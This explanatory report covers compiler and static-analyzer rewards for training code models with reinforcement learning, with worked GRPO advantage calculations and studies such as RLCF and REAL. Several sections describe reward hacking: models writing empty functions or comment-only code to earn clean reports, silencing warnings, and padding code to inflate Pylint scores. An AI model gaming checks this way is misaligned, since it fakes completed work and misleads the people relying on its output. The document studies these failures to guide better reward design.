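# Pass-or-fail and graded rewards from compilers and static analyzers

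## Compiler messages, analyzer warnings and how a model learns from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it produces. When a model writes a program for a given task, an automatic procedure assigns the program a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The reward usually comes from running tests, but it can also come from tools that check code without running it. Compilers translate source code into a runnable program and reject what they cannot translate. Static analyzers, such as Pylint and mypy for Python, look for faults in the source text.

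A reward based on a compiler or static analyzer can be pass-or-fail, with full credit for a clean result and none otherwise, or graded, with many possible values that depend on the number, kind or location of the tool's messages. The choice affects how much a model can learn from partly correct programs and which shortcuts raise its reward.

The short function below, written in Rust, a compiled language with strict type checking, gives such a tool something to report:

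```rust
1  use core::any;
2
3  pub fn mk_int(small: bool) -> usize {
4      if small {
5          return (1);
6      }
7      let i: isize = 3;
8      return i;
9  }
```

The function combines three cases from the Rust compiler's test suite: a wrong return type, unnecessary parentheses and unused imports. The messages keep the compiler's wording, and the line numbers refer to the combined function.

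| Severity | Rule code | Primary location | Message | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warning | `unused_imports` | line 1 | unused import: `core::any` | none printed |
| warning | `unused_parens` | line 5 | unnecessary parentheses around `return` value | `return 1;` |
| error | `E0308` | line 8 | mismatched types: expected `usize`, found `isize` | `return i.try_into().unwrap();` |

The type `usize` holds whole numbers from zero up, while `isize` also allows negative ones. Line 3 declares the function's return type as `usize`, but line 8 returns an `isize`.

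### The parts of a diagnostic

Each row of the table is one diagnostic. Rust's *Errors and lints*, a chapter of the compiler developers' guide, lists the parts of a diagnostic. The severity is the level of the message, the rule code identifies the kind of problem, and the primary location is the code at the center of the problem. A diagnostic can also have secondary locations, which mark other relevant code. For the type error, the secondary location is the word `usize` on line 3, because the return type makes `isize` wrong. Neither location is on line 7, where the programmer wrote `isize` and where the simplest repair would go.

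Some diagnostics include a suggested fix, which the compiler labels with a confidence level. Rust's *JSON Output*, which documents the machine-readable form of these messages, defines the levels. A tool should apply a "MachineApplicable" fix automatically, while a "MaybeIncorrect" fix should give valid code that may not be what the programmer wanted. Valid code can still fail at run time. The fix for the type error, for example, converts the number to a `usize` and crashes the program if the number does not fit. The value 3 fits, but a negative number would not, so in another function the same fix could replace a compile error with a run-time crash, without any warning from the compiler.

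A script that computes a reward normally reads the machine-readable form, but it can miscount errors. In the sample output in Rust's guide, the closing line "aborting due to previous error" is a separate message at the level "error", with no rule code or location. A script that counted every message at that level would find two errors in a program that has one.

### Errors, warnings, analyzers and verifiers

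A compiler error blocks the build, which leaves no program to run tests on, while a warning lets the build finish. Most of Rust's warnings come from lints, which are checks whose level the programmer can change. Whether a problem is treated as an error or a lint is partly a matter of policy. Rust's developers made dead code a lint because a hard error would make it painful to reorganize a program. Programmers can also turn a lint into an error. Both lint tests behind the opening function do this, and under that setting a pair of needless parentheses stops the build. A reward for code that compiles therefore depends on the compiler's settings.

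Checks also run at different stages. The parentheses lint needs only the program's syntax, so it runs early. Most lints need type information and run late, after the compiler has checked types and memory use. If an error halts compilation before then, the late lints don't run. Fixing the error can reveal new warnings, so an improved program may show more warnings than before.

Static analyzers typically run separately from the compiler and look for a wider range of problems, including security weaknesses and poor style. They rely on patterns and approximations, so they can raise false alarms and miss real faults. With a program verifier, such as Dafny, the programmer writes down a property, for example that a sorting function returns its items in ascending order, and the verifier tries to prove that it holds for every permitted input. The proof covers only that property, so a function that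 always returns an empty list would also pass, because an empty list counts as being in ascending order.

A false positive is a diagnostic on code that has nothing wrong with it. Pylint's rule W0143 flags comparisons with a function because the programmer might have left out the parentheses that would call it. Often the programmer did leave them out, but a program may also correctly compare a function it received with a default function to see whether the user supplied a new one. A model that loses reward for such correct comparisons learns to avoid them.

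A checker is sound for a given kind of fault if every program it accepts is free of that fault. Mypy, which checks types in Python, is not sound for type errors. In an example from mypy's *Error codes for optional checks*, a program imports a type named `Cat` from a module that mypy cannot find, and a comment silences the message about the missing module. Mypy then treats `Cat` as `Any`, a type that is compatible with everything, so it produces no diagnostic when a call passes a number to a function that needs a `Cat`. An optional check reports that `Cat` has become `Any`, but it is off by default. A training setup that lacks a project's libraries and ignores missing imports would miss the same kind of error and reward faulty programs as if they were clean.

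### From a score to a changed model

The training method in much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, give its formulas and apply them to a reward based on static analyzers. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several programs for the same task. These form a rollout group.
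2. The reward procedure gives each program a score.
3. The training code compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the program's advantage.
4. The training code adjusts the model so that the tokens (the short pieces of text from which the model builds a program) become more likely where the advantage is positive and less likely where it is negative.

For a group of G programs with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of program i is

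```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G)) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)
```

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the opening function. Program A is clean, and Program B compiles with one warning. Program C is the opening function itself, with one error and two warnings. Program D has only the type error. A pass-or-fail reward for a clean report gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The differences from the mean are 0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others. The mean of their squares is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing the differences by 0.433 gives A an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each.

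A graded reward of minus one per diagnostic gives 0, −1, −3 and −1 instead. The mean is −1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.09.

| Program | Diagnostics | Advantage, pass-or-fail | Advantage, count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| B | one warning | −0.58 | +0.23 |
| C | one error, two warnings | −0.58 | −1.61 |
| D | one error | −0.58 | +0.23 |

The pass-or-fail reward pushes B down as hard as C, although B compiles and C does not. The count distinguishes B from C, but it also makes D more likely, even though D does not compile. With either reward, only score differences within the group matter, so a group in which every program scores the same produces no push.

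GRPO computes one advantage for the whole program and applies it to every token. If program C has a negative advantage because of lines 1, 5 and 8, the tokens on line 3 also become less likely, although nothing is wrong with them. This error may average out over many groups, since good programs also contain lines like line 3, but the signal is noisy.

Two further terms in the training objective keep each step small. The first compares each token's new probability with its probability under the model that wrote the program. In Robeyns and Aitchison's settings, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once that probability has grown by 28%, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage stops improving it once that probability has fallen by 20%. The second term is a small penalty for drifting far from a fixed reference model.

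### The same function under five rewards

The opening function gets a different score under each of the main designs. The severity-weighted score in the table uses a formula from Robeyns and Aitchison. They multiply the number of findings at each severity by a weight, add the results to get W, and set the score to 1/(1 + W). Their weights are 0.5 for an informational finding, 1 for low severity, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. Their tool checks Python, so rating the Rust type error as critical and the two warnings as low is this report's choice, made for illustration.

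| Design | Rule | Score of the opening function |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 1 for a clean report, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Count | −1 per diagnostic | −3 |
| Severity-weighted | 1/(1 + W) | 1/(1 + 12), about 0.08 |
| Line-level | −1 for the tokens on each line that a diagnostic names as its primary location | −1 on lines 1, 5 and 8, and 0 elsewhere |
| Change-based | diagnostics before an edit minus diagnostics after it | none until the model makes an edit |

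The scores differ in how they change as the model repairs the function. If it changes `isize` to `usize` on line 7, the function compiles and two warnings remain. The count rises from −3 to −2, and the severity-weighted score rises from 0.08 to 0.33. If the model instead removes the import and the parentheses but leaves the type error, the function still does not compile. The count nevertheless rises to −1, twice the increase for making the function compile, while the severity-weighted score rises only to 0.09.

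The line-level design penalizes line 8, where the compiler found the mismatch, but the repair is on line 7, which gets no penalty. A change-based reward gives +1 for the edit to line 7 regardless of where the diagnostic pointed, but it requires the model to revise its code and the tool to run again after each revision.

All five rewards are based on the tool's report, which is a stand-in for working code. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a model can get a clean report from the compiler by deleting the function and the import, or by adding an instruction to ignore the warnings and accepting the conversion that may crash.

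### Where these rewards are in use

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 that use reinforcement learning on software tasks. It sorts rewards into five types: execution, similarity to a reference answer, retrieval quality, test coverage, and preference (judged by people or another model). Execution rewards are the most common, but they include both compiling a program and running its tests, so the review's tables do not show how many systems depend on the compiler alone.

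Several systems use compiler feedback, usually alongside tests. CodeRL, which writes programs from a description, uses graded penalties. CoTran translates programs between languages, using the compiler to check syntax and tests to check behavior. PRL-Coder uses the compiler to verify altered versions of a program and derives feedback on individual steps from the results. Some systems that turn images into code subtract reward when the code does not compile or cannot be displayed.

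Rewards from static analyzers are much rarer. Masud and colleagues mention analyzers mainly as a future way to tie graded rewards to something verifiable. Two of the security-repair systems they cover, PairCode and SecRepair, reward resemblance to a reference fix instead of using an analyzer, even though an analyzer seems well suited to the task. They point out that such resemblance does not make code correct or secure. Their list leaves out Robeyns and Aitchison, who had already trained three small models on findings from Pylint, mypy and other analyzers.

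In their survey, Masud and colleagues warn against weighted sums in which a good score on a stand-in measure can make up for failed execution. They recommend a gate, where the other score counts only if the program passes the execution check. Robeyns and Aitchison used a weighted sum in their experiment, with 20% for correct formatting, 30% for the share of tests passed and 50% for code quality. Under that formula, a correctly formatted program with no analyzer findings scores 0.7 even if it fails every test, while one that passes every test but has findings with a weighted total of nine scores 0.55.

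A model in training may or may not learn to exploit this incentive. To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of programs, one from a model trained with the quality score and one from a model trained without it, without saying which was which. People preferred the program from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is fairly good evidence against crude tricks such as emptied functions, which a reader would notice. It is weaker evidence against faults that are hard to see by reading the code, because the judges only had to choose the snippet they thought was higher quality, and the comparison covered only one of the three models.

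## Rewarding only a clean result

In symbols, a pass-or-fail reward is

```
r(y) = 1 if program y passes the check, otherwise 0
```

The condition for passing depends on the tool. For a compiler, the program has to build. For a static analyzer, the report has to be empty, or at least contain no violations of the rules the designer cares about. For a verifier, the tool has to prove the stated property, and a proof attempt that times out normally counts as a failure. Some systems use rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. This makes no difference to the advantages under GRPO, because the formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

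A clean report becomes harder to get as programs grow. Suppose a program has 20 places where it might trigger a diagnostic, and the model avoids triggering one at each place 90% of the time, independently of the others. The report is then clean 12% of the time, or 1.5% of the time with 40 such places. This matters because a model can learn from a pass-or-fail reward only if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

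### Groups in which every program scores the same

If a model passes the check on some task with probability p, then N independent programs all pass with probability p^N and all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that gives GRPO something to compare, is

```
P(mixed) = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N
```

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, N = 8 | Mixed groups, N = 16 | Mixed groups, N = 64 |
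|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |

With 16 programs per task, 28% of groups are usable if the model succeeds 2% of the time, and 15% are usable if it succeeds 99% of the time. The reward therefore gives little signal on tasks that are too hard or already mastered. Larger groups help, but the compute needed to generate and check the programs grows in proportion.

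A group with identical scores can still change the model slightly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies to such a group. If the model has already moved away from the reference, a group of 16 failures pulls it back slightly.

The experiments in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) came close to the worst case. They used a model with about a billion parameters and rewarded correct answers to grade-school math problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, 62.6% of responses had the right format but only 0.08% were correct. At that rate, all eight responses in a group are wrong with probability 0.994, and only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step training run would be mixed. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough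 for about 80% of groups to be mixed. Similarly, a prompt that shows a model how to satisfy a checker can bring a coding task into the useful range before training starts.

An average success rate can hide the problem. If a model always passes half of its tasks and never passes the other half, its average is 50%, but every group is all passes or all failures. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with recorded solve rates. The figure for a compiler or an analyzer could be higher or lower, depending on how success rates vary across tasks. It is easy to measure during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging it from the first step, since the set of tasks with mixed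 results shrinks as the model improves.

Several methods try to limit the waste. *EP-GRPO* (2026) gives an overview:

- DAPO, a variant of GRPO, throws out groups with identical scores and samples again.
- GRESO tries to predict which tasks will give such groups and skips them.
- RL-ZVP keeps them and derives a learning signal from how uncertain the model was at each token.

Discarding groups keeps each training batch full but requires generating more programs. At a success rate of 2%, it takes about 3.6 groups of 16, or 58 programs, to get one mixed group. At 99%, it takes about 108 programs. The model also learns nothing from the discarded groups. If it leaves exactly one warning in every program it writes for some task, DAPO will discard that task every time, even though one small edit might produce a clean report.

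### One success in sixteen

When a group is mixed, the size of each advantage depends on how rare the result was. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the advantages for a two-valued reward. With p now standing for the share of the group that passed,

```
A_pass = +sqrt((1 − p) / p)
A_fail = −sqrt(p / (1 − p))
```

If one program in 16 passes, p is 1/16. The successful program gets an advantage of √15, about +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If 15 of the 16 pass, each success gets about +0.26 and the single failure gets about −3.87. With a static analyzer, the one failure on a task the model has mastered may be a correct program that triggered a false positive, and it then receives the largest penalty that a group of 16 can produce.

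The advantages apply to single programs. For the group as a whole, Bay and Yearick show that one GRPO update, before clipping and the drift penalty, equals

```
update = σ × (average direction of the passing programs − average direction of the failing ones)
σ = sqrt(k(N − k)) / N
```

where k is the number of programs that passed, and a program's direction is the change to the model that would make that program more likely. For one success in 16, σ is 0.24. For an even split it is 0.5, so a group with a single success still gives about half the push of an evenly divided one. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, uses σ² in place of σ, and the single success then gets less than a quarter of the push of an even split. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial tasks, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest tasks while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

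Mroueh also proves that repeated GRPO updates raise the success rate above the reference model's, provided that the reference model sometimes succeeds. The proof assumes that training can reach any policy (any assignment of probabilities to outputs) and that the exact success rate is known. A real training run estimates that rate from 16 programs, and if none of them passes, the update has no successful program to reinforce.

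This extra weight on rare successes is useful when the success is a good program, but GRPO gives the same weight to a program that passed by a trick.

### What a generic check leaves open

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers in Rust, and the model writes this:

```rust
pub fn sort_items(_items: &mut [i32]) {}
```

The function doesn't sort anything, but it compiles without a warning because the underscore marks the unused parameter as intentional. It also always terminates and never panics (Rust's term for stopping on a run-time error).

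Compiling, terminating and not panicking are properties that make sense for any program. This makes them easy to check, but it also means they cannot distinguish a program that does the task from one that does not. To exclude the empty function, a check has to be specific to the task. For a sorting function, for example, it could require that the items after the call are in ascending order and are the same items as before. Someone has to write such a property or a set of tests for every task.

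A generic reward can favor the empty function. Suppose the model writes 16 programs, of which 14 are real attempts and two are empty. Real attempts are difficult, so only two of them compile, while both empty programs do. Four of the 16 programs pass, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The advantages of the real attempts add up to 2 × 1.73 − 12 × 0.58, or about −3.5, and those of the empty programs to about +3.5. The update therefore makes empty programs more likely and real attempts less likely, even though two of the real attempts received the full reward.

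Researchers knew about this risk when they first used compilers as rewards. The survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) lists CompCoder as using compiler feedback as a reward for writing and completing Python code. Jain, Adiole and colleagues then built RLCF, a method for when no tests are available, in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023). They expected that a model rewarded by a compiler alone could avoid errors by ending the program immediately, so they paired the compiler with a second signal.

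In RLCF, a generated Java program that fails the compiler's checks gets a reward of −1. Jain and colleagues included unused variables in these checks as well as compile errors. If the program passes, a second language model receives it and a reference solution to the same task, both unlabeled, and scores how likely each is to be the reference. The reward is then between −1 and 1, and it is high when the generated program scores above the actual reference. This graded score keeps programs that pass the checks close to the task.

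Each signal failed on its own. One prompt asked for a program that prints "bust" if three integers add up to 22 or more, and "win" otherwise. The model trained with only the compiler's signal wrote code that passed every static check but made no sense as an answer. When the second language model provided the only signal, the trained model's code closely resembled the reference but contained trivial errors.

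Jain and colleagues also compared RLCF with an adaptation of CodeRL whose reward depended only on whether the code compiled, with 1 for success and −1 for failure. They then fine-tuned all the models on part of a set of short Java problems and tested them on other problems from that set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by at least one attempt when the models had one attempt and when they had 100.

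| Model | Training | Compiles, 1 attempt | Compiles, 100 attempts | Passes tests, 1 attempt | Passes tests, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350M) | no reinforcement learning | 60.7 | 94.3 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| CodeGen (350M) | compile reward only | 72.4 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| CodeGen (350M) | RLCF | 71.8 | 94.3 | 5.1 | 13.4 |
| CodeT5 (770M) | no reinforcement learning | 56.4 | 91.2 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
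| CodeT5 (770M) | compile reward only | 61.7 | 93.3 | 4.2 | 12.9 |
| CodeT5 (770M) | RLCF | 62.7 | 92.8 | 6.3 | 16.5 |

When CodeGen was rewarded only for compiling, many more of its programs compiled, but slightly fewer worked. With the same reward, CodeT5's success rate stayed the same with one attempt and rose with 100 attempts. A compile-only reward therefore does not always harm a model, but neither model's gain in compiling brought a matching gain in programs that worked on the first attempt.

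The advantage of RLCF itself is less clear for CodeGen than it looks in the table. Supervised training alone on the same Java programs brought the one-attempt test score to 5.2%, slightly above RLCF's 5.1%. All of these models are also tiny and weak by current standards, so the experiment is more useful as an early demonstration of the problem than as a guide to the size of the effect today.

### A clean report combined with tests

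Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, carried the idea over to static analyzers. Their method, REAL, scores each program in two ways. The first score comes from a detector, which pays 1 if it finds nothing and 0 if it finds anything at all. The second is the share of the task's tests that the program passes, so this half of the reward is graded. The two combine as

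```
r = α × r_quality + (1 − α) × r_function
```

where α sets the balance between them. A program that does not run, because of a syntax error or a crash, gets −1 instead.

The detector differs between tasks. For security, Yao and colleagues wrote their own analyzer, which looks for paths from untrusted input to a sensitive operation. It would flag a program that pastes a user's text directly into a database query, since an attacker could use the text to change what the query does (an SQL injection). They designed it to miss as little as possible, accepting some false alarms. For maintainability they used mypy, whose reports include missing type annotations.

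| Benchmark | Training tasks | Test tasks | What the detector looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 655 | 164 | 17 kinds of security weakness |
| SafeSQL | 339 | 85 | SQL injection |
| APPS+ | 2,038 | 519 | type errors and other maintainability problems |

REAL trains versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. It does not need mixed groups, but it too stops learning from a reward that never changes, because once the second network has learned to predict that reward, the difference is close to zero.

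Yao and colleagues added tests because of early experiments on a different dataset, where the model was rewarded on the quality score alone and learned to write empty code or only comments. An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so the detector gave it the maximum score.

They later ran each reward separately on the three benchmarks. The results below are for the largest model on SafeSQL and the smallest on APPS+. "Function" is the share of tasks on which the program passed all the tests, "quality" is the share on which the detector found nothing, and "joint" is the share on which both were true.

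| Training reward | SafeSQL, 7B: function | quality | joint | APPS+, 0.5B: function | quality | joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 0.882 | 0.588 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.050 |
| Tests only | 0.871 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.075 |
| Detector only | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.635 | 0.044 | 0.998 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.859 | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.306 | 0.956 | 0.291 |

The 7B model trained only on tests had a joint score of just 0.035. Before training, 88% of its programs were free of SQL injection. Training on tests made more of its programs work, but only 6% were still safe. The tests did not require unsafe queries, but they gave no credit for safe ones. When trained with both rewards, the model passed the tests almost as often (0.859, against 0.871 with tests alone), and every program was safe.

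The 0.5B model failed in the opposite way. After training on the detector alone, it wrote clean code for 99.8% of the APPS+ tasks, but the share for which it wrote working code fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. It is unclear from these scores whether the failing programs were empty, like those in the early experiments, or merely wrong.

Detector-only training did much less harm to the larger models. On APPS+, the share of working programs fell from 0.499 to 0.466 at 3B and from 0.590 to 0.565 at 7B. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model improved from 0.299 to 0.342. This may be because a model that already writes many working programs can clean them up without changing what they do, while a weak model can get a clean report more easily by writing a trivial program. Larger models may still learn to write trivial programs if they are trained for longer.

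The combined reward does not rule out this shortcut. Yao and colleagues describe the two scores as averaged, which corresponds to α = 0.5. An empty program that runs but fails every test then earns 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but has one finding. Robeyns and Aitchison's weighted sum has the same weakness. However, a program that is both clean and correct earns 1, twice as much as either of these programs, and that was enough in these experiments.

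Each half of the reward can also still distinguish between programs when the other no longer does. Yao and colleagues followed the 0.5B model through training on SafeSQL and found that the quality score leveled off before the test score. The model first learned to pass user input to the database safely, and only later corrected a query that combined two conditions with "and" where the task said "or". By then the detector was giving nearly every program the same score, but the tests still separated better programs from worse ones.

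Another experiment replaced the detector with security tests, which run the program and check for unsafe behavior. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model reached a joint score of 0.317 when trained with security tests and 0.616 when trained with the detector. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the same detector measured quality in the final evaluation. But the detector-trained model also passed more of the functional tests (0.756 against 0.634), which are scored without the detector. Quality figures throughout the study reflect only the faults that the detector can find.

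REAL shows fairly clearly that an analyzer's verdict is useful in training when tests accompany it. It does not test whether a pass-or-fail verdict is the best way to use the analyzer, because none of its training runs counted findings. One of Yao and colleagues' examples shows what a pass-or-fail verdict could miss. In a function that converts temperatures, mypy reports three problems: a missing return type, and two places where the code does arithmetic on a text value. Declaring the temperature as a number would fix two of the three, but the quality score would stay at 0.

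### Many models with a perfect score

Even when a pass-or-fail reward gives plenty of signal, it doesn't determine which passing programs the model should write. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from this observation. A model that writes the same clean program every time has an average reward of 1, as does a model that spreads its output over a thousand different clean programs, or any mixture of the two. Infinitely many policies therefore achieve the highest possible reward.

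In practice, the penalty for drifting from the original model breaks the tie. Let a(y) be the probability with which the original model writes program y, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then unique:

```
p(y) is proportional to a(y) × exp(r(y) / β)
```

Every passing program's original probability is multiplied by the same factor, so passing programs keep their relative probabilities. As β approaches zero, the probability of failing programs also approaches zero. The result is the filtered model, which has the same output distribution as the original model with all failures discarded.

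This result is reassuring about diversity but less so about empty programs. Suppose 8% of the original model's outputs are real programs that compile, 2% are empty programs, which also compile, and 90% fail to compile. By Dymetman's formula, a β of about 0.23 raises the share that compile from 10% to 90%. The proportions among them stay the same, so 72% of the outputs are now real programs that compile and 18% are empty. Empty programs become nine times as common even in this ideal outcome, where the penalty works as intended.

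Actual training is likely to do worse, because a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. It can easily learn to write the same valid program every time, but to reproduce the right proportions among all valid programs, its probabilities at every token must be consistent with one another. When β is small, a gain in the pass rate outweighs everything else, and among the policies the model can reach, those with the highest pass rates tend to repeat a few outputs.

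Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid. The model generates each symbol based only on the one before it, so the first symbol cannot directly affect the last. With β at 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about half of its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

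The same small model could have stayed closer to the filtered model, but only by producing invalid sequences more often. The policy that covered the valid sequences best, by one standard measure, was valid 39% of the time. Dymetman favors training objectives that reward such coverage directly, and using them for code would involve the same tradeoff between variety and programs that compile. He presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. In his example, it also occurred with a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, but it was much less severe when training started from a policy trained with a larger β.

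RLCF's compile-only runs give mixed evidence on whether rewarding only compilation reduces variety in real code. After training, CodeGen's programs compiled more often with one attempt, but the model solved fewer problems with 100 attempts, as one would expect if its attempts had become more alike. CodeT5 improved on both measures. A loss of variety would also hurt GRPO, because a model that writes nearly the same program 16 times will usually get 16 identical scores.

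A graded reward does not remove this difficulty, because Dymetman's argument applies to any reward that gives its highest value to several outputs. If a model loses one point per diagnostic, every program without diagnostics gets the best possible score, zero, whether it sorts the list or does nothing. Counting diagnostics improves on a pass-or-fail reward only by distinguishing among programs that still have some.

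## Counting errors and warnings

The simplest graded reward counts the diagnostics in the tool's report. If n is the count, three forms are common:

```
minus the count:       r = −n
decreasing function:   r = 1 / (1 + n)
count per statement:   r = −n / (number of statements)
```

If the reward is minus the count, going from 20 diagnostics to 19 raises it as much as going from one to none. The decreasing function keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and most of the increase comes from removing the last few diagnostics. Removing the last one adds 0.5, while going from 20 to 19 adds about 0.002. A plain count favors short programs, so the third form adjusts for length, measured in either statements or lines.

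The choice between the first two forms matters most when one program in a rollout group has far more diagnostics than the others. Suppose four programs have 0, 1, 2 and 20:

| Diagnostics | Advantage, minus the count | Advantage, 1/(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.70 | +1.53 |
| 1 | +0.58 | +0.09 |
| 2 | +0.45 | −0.40 |
| 20 | −1.73 | −1.22 |

With the plain count, the fourth program raises the standard deviation so much that the clean program is reinforced only slightly more than the one with two diagnostics. The decreasing function keeps a large difference between the two. This is useful because a single mistake can produce a count of 20.

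### One mistake, many errors

The Rust function below adds one table of word counts to another. `HashMap` is Rust's standard table type, and a program has to import it before using it.

```rust
1   pub fn merge(
2       old: HashMap<String, u32>,
3       more: HashMap<String, u32>,
4   ) -> HashMap<String, u32> {
5       let mut total: HashMap<String, u32> = old;
6       for (word, n) in more {
7           *total.entry(word).or_insert(0) += n;
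8           println!("added {word}");
9
10      println!("{} words merged", more.len());
11      total
12  }
```

The function has four faults. Line 9 is missing the brace that closes the loop, and `HashMap` is not imported. The other two faults concern ownership. In Rust, code that passes on a value such as a string or a table usually gives up ownership of it and cannot use it again. Line 7 moves `word` into the table, but line 8 then prints it. The loop on line 6 uses up `more`, but line 10 then reads its length. The compiler's borrow checker catches such mistakes.

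Once the brace is in place, the compiler reports four errors for the one missing import, one for each line where `HashMap` appears. If the program used the type 30 times, the same missing import would produce 30 errors. The penalty then depends on how often the program uses the type, even though adding one line would remove the whole penalty. Rust's compiler limits such cascades somewhat. It generally does not report further errors about a value whose type it could not determine, so lines 6 to 10 add no errors.

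Some compilers also stop after a set number of errors. Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++, stops after 20 by default. With that limit, a program with 25 errors and one with 200 get the same count, and a model that repairs 100 of the 200 gets the same reward as if it had repaired none.

### Errors hidden behind other errors

The compiler does not report all the faults in `merge` at once. If a programmer repairs them in the order in which they come to light, the count goes 1, 4, 2, 0:

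| Version | Faults left | Errors reported | Advantage, minus the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 4 | 1 (unclosed brace) | +0.51 |
| Brace added | 3 | 4 (unknown type `HashMap`) | −1.52 |
| Import added | 2 | 2 (use of a value already given up) | −0.17 |
| `more` and `word` copied before use | 0 | 0 | +1.18 |

The first repair is correct and must be made before anything else can be checked, but it lowers the reward from −1 to −4. The last column shows what happens if a model writes all four versions as one rollout group: GRPO raises the probability of the version with every fault and lowers the probability of the version with only the brace fixed most. Switching to 1/(1 + n) doesn't help, because the scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.33 and 1 rank the versions in the same order. A pass-or-fail reward scores the three broken versions alike, so it at least doesn't favor the worst one.

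The cause is the order of the compiler's phases, as it is for the lints that run only after type checking. According to Rust's *Overview of the compiler*, the compiler parses the text, works out what each name refers to, checks types, and then builds a simplified form of the program called MIR. The borrow checker runs on MIR.

A test in the Rust compiler's test suite confirms that a parse error can hide other errors. The code in Rust's *parser-recovery-1.rs* lacks a closing brace, calls a function `foo` that does not exist, and contains the unfinished expression `y.`, but the file lists only the missing brace as an expected error. Debian's *parser-recovery-1.stderr*, a copy of the expected output that the Linux distribution ships with version 1.87 of the compiler, also lists only that error.

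A related test, Rust's *parser-recovery-2.rs*, shows that the error count can change between compiler versions even when the program does not. The file has a closing parenthesis where a brace should be. An older version of the test, kept in the code repository of Google's Fuchsia operating system, lists four expected errors: the wrong parenthesis, the unfinished expression, and two unknown names. A later version contains the same code but lists only the parenthesis error. If the reward is minus the error count, upgrading the compiler would raise this program's reward from −4 to −1. A training run therefore needs a fixed compiler version, and scores from runs with different versions are not comparable.

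Type errors hide borrow-checker errors in a similar way. In Rust's source code, the borrow checker skips any function that an earlier phase has marked as containing errors. If the two ownership faults in `merge` were in a separate function, the missing import would not necessarily hide them, and the count after the first repair could be 6 instead of 4. The count therefore also depends on how the model divides its code into functions.

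In *How to approach a huge number of compiler errors*, a thread on Rust's user forum, one programmer wants to estimate how long it will take to fix a given number of errors. This is difficult because fixing a syntax or type error can reveal new type or borrow-checker errors. Fixing a borrow-checker error should not reveal syntax or type errors, because the borrow checker runs last. The phase in which a program fails is therefore often a better guide to progress than the number of errors.

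### Dividing by the length of the program

Counts per statement have a different weakness, which the score built into Pylint illustrates. Pylint's *Standard Checkers* gives the default formula:

```
score = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactor + convention) / statements)
```

"Refactor" messages suggest restructuring the code, and "convention" messages concern style. The score is 0 if there is a fatal message. Informational messages do not count, and an error weighs five times as much as any other message that counts.

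Suppose a program of 20 statements has one error and three warnings. The weighted total is 8, and the score is 10 − 10 × 8/20, or 6.0. The model can raise the score by repairing the code or by making it longer:

| Change to the program | Weighted total | Statements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Fix one warning | 7 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Fix all three warnings | 5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Add 20 harmless statements | 8 | 40 | 8.0 |
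| Fix the error | 3 | 20 | 8.5 |

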